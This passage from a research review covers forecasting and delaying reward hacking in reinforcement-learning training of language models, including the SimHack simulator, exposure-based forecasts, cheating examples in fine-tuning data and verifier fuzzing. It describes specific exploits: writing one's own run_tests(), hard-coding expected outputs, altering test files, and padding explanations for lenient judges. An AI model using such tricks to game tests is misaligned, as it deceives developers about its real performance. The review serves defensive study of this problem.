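For behavior k (correct or hack) on problem i, the update is

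Δᵢₖ ← Δᵢₖ + ρ(AᵢₖΔᵢₖ + bᵢₖ),

where ρ follows the learning rate. The term with A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts in the batch.

The simulator uses learned vectors to model how training on one problem affects behavior on others. Each combination of problem and behavior has a sender vector and a receiver vector. The simulator averages the sender vectors of the correct and hacking rollouts, weighted by their advantages, into a single vector e for the batch. bᵢₖ is the dot product of e with the receiver vector for behavior k on problem i, and A is computed the same way from its own vectors. If the sender vector for hacks on one problem points in the same direction as the receiver vector for hacks on another, rewarding the first makes the second more likely. A table with a separate effect for every pair of combinations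 would need nearly 4 million entries for the 992 problems in the main environment.

The full simulator also smooths the updates with a running average. Deng and colleagues fit the vectors to complete training runs, called reference runs, by choosing the values that make the behavior observed at each step most likely. For a new recipe, they estimate the starting probabilities from the untrained model's rollouts and simulate training 100 times. Because the draws are random, the simulations give a distribution of onset steps.

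### The test on eight recipes

The data come from 325 GRPO runs with 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model could supply its own run_tests() function, the exploit described in the first section. In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and the reward accepted any program that passed them, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with one recipe, and then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. Each of these eight recipes had ten real runs with different seeds. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half, using the median onset of one half as the value to predict and the median of the other half as a competing forecast.

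| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
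| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for five real runs.

The zeros in the first row probably mean that most runs at the lower learning rate never reached 50% hacking. The last training step then counts as the onset, which makes the forecast trivial. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, and SimHack is still more accurate for six of the seven remaining recipes.

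SimHack has little advantage in predicting early onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which the earliest fifth of runs would reach onset, and penalized forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. SimHack's average penalty was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs. With 32 rollouts per problem, its penalty was almost four times that of the real runs.

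The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate the starting probabilities. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 rollouts per problem, about a million in total, or roughly as many as 20 training runs generate. Each starting model needs this sampling only once, and fewer rollouts might be enough.

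### How much runs of the same recipe differ

Five real runs predict the onset poorly because it varies so much between seeds. For the seven informative recipes, the medians of two sets of five runs differed by 27% on average. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, this difference implies a standard deviation for single runs of about 45% of the median. The same calculation gives about 15% when easy problems come first and over 70% when hack-prone problems come last.

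With a median onset at step 100 and a standard deviation of 45 steps, one run in ten would reach onset before step 42, and one in ten after step 158. Even a perfect forecast of the median would be off by an average of 36 steps for a single run. Single runs are also a weak basis for comparing recipes. If one recipe's median onset is 30% later than another's, comparing one run of each would rank them in the wrong order nearly a third of the time.

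This variation also suggests that SimHack's score somewhat overstates its accuracy. Even a perfect forecast of the true median should miss the median of five real runs by about 19% on average, because the median of so few runs is noisy. SimHack's error of 12.9% is lower, but this is probably partly luck, since there were only seven recipes.

Seeing the start of a run may not help much either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested methods for forecasting language-model training from a run's settings, code and first 20%. No method reliably distinguished runs that would eventually fail from healthy ones.

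### What moves the onset

A higher starting hack rate doesn't guarantee an earlier onset. Prime Intellect found that more common words took over sooner, but it changed only the word, not the starting model. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and found that one with a higher hack rate can take much longer to reach onset. Starting models can also differ in how often they solve the problems honestly.

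More rollouts per problem can make the onset earlier. Deng and colleagues point out that extra rollouts make a rare exploit easier to find. GRPO also gives a lone hack a larger advantage in a larger group, 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Under the growth laws, a very rare exploit should therefore spread about twice as fast with groups of 64.

Reward hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

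They also designed new orderings by hand to delay hacking, chose the four that looked best in SimHack, and trained real models on them. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings of the same problems. Before onset, the share of programs that were correct without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The delay is the study's most practical result, because it nearly doubles the usable length of training without changing the reward or the problems.

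SimHack's contribution to that delay is less clear, because Deng and colleagues didn't train models on the designs it ranked lower. Across the eight orderings, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. A forecast that separated the four new designs from the ordinary orderings, but ranked each group at random, would average 0.76. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that SimHack can pick the best of several good designs.

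SimHack's vectors also indicate which problems spread hacking most strongly to others. In the environment with visible examples, a sample program from the top-ranked problem returns memorized answers for three inputs and 0 for almost all others. A developer could inspect or remove such problems, but the paper doesn't report results from training without them.

### What SimHack has to know in advance

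The learned vectors are specific to particular problems, so SimHack can't simulate a recipe with new problems. It also needs a detector that labels hacks in the reference runs. If a larger model finds an exploit that the small model never used, those runs contain no information about it. The test only covered scaling from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far larger. All eight recipes in the main test had the same loophole.

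The 50% threshold is late for a developer who wants to prevent hacking. SimHack simulates the whole curve, so a developer could also read off when the curve reaches 2%, but Deng and colleagues didn't test how accurate that prediction would be.

Deng and colleagues argue that forecasting a known exploit is worthwhile because complex environments are hard to repair completely. Delaying the onset also keeps the detector out of the reward, so training doesn't push the model to evade it.

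### Forecasting which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, rank exploits without any reference runs. They studied AI judges that accept worthless answers to math problems, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Their forecast is that the model will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure,

exposure = 256 × p × f,

where p is how often the starting model produces the pattern, f is how often the judge accepts it, and 256 is the number of rollouts per step. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded hacks in the first step.

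The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to use them at different rates, then ran GRPO with seven judges. They dated the onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations at which a pattern's share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points. Twelve of the 36 main runs had an onset, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which pattern would come first in 6 of the 12, and the model's starting rate alone did so in 2.

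The onset step was close to 281 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before onset. This agrees with the growth law for exploits that are rare relative to the group size, which was eight rollouts here.

They then recorded forecasts for six new runs, each with just two patterns added by fine-tuning. In one run, where the exposure was 3.33, they predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and the real onset was step 60. They predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and every onset fell inside its window. But the windows allow an error of nearly a factor of two in either direction. Every onset also came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a developer relying on the central forecast would have acted too late each time.

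High exposure does not always lead to an onset of hacking. No run on easy problems had an onset, even with exposures as high as 9.4. An accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems, where most other rollouts fail, as on easy ones.

The forecast also applies only to the first exploit. In six runs, another pattern reached onset later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first one.

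### Hacking examples in fine-tuning data

Earlier fine-tuning can make hacking more likely without raising the measured hack rate. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution file and a file with the test that checks the solution, and it can cheat by changing either the problem or the test.

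Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL directly, and two learned to hack. More of the eight learned to hack when the researchers first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and two reached peak hack rates of 80% to 90%. All the examples passed the test, but about 1.2% of them cheated. The researchers kept the cheating examples, as a developer who filtered only by test results would. The hack rate was close to zero at the start of RL, so it would have given little warning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that reached 80% to 90%, the researchers also tried removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout RL.

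In a second experiment, they fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In all three models, hacking started later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama 3.2 3B's final hacking rate was near 80% with any of the three shares, while Qwen2.5 3B's was only 19% with the smallest share and about 50% with the others.

The number of cheating examples seems to matter less than their share of the data set. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on the full data set, which contained about 190 cheats, but reached about 80% after training on a smaller set with 100.

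However, a developer can't predict the outcome from the data alone. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, even after fine-tuning on the cheating examples. Golechha and colleagues also found that Olmo and GPT-OSS models behaved differently after fine-tuning on documents about exploits.

### Testing the reward before training

A developer can also look for flaws in the reward itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a checker many unusual answers to find wrong ones it accepts. Fuzzing can reveal an exploit in time to fix it, but doesn't predict when a model would start using that exploit.

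Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, predict what kind of failure a flawed reward will cause. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, a task where they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measured how often each flawed reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low.

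One reward didn't penalize irrelevant reasons. It gave the worse explanation a higher score in 21% of pairs and scored explanations too high on average. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another reward checked only the decision and did no better than chance at comparing explanations. It caused a different failure. The model already earned the maximum reward, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Predicting that failure also required a short pilot run to measure how often the reward reached its maximum. The first reward did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

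Tests of a verifier on a fixed set of answers can become outdated as the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Forecasts that use the acceptance rate measured before training, as exposure does, could therefore underestimate the risk later in a run.
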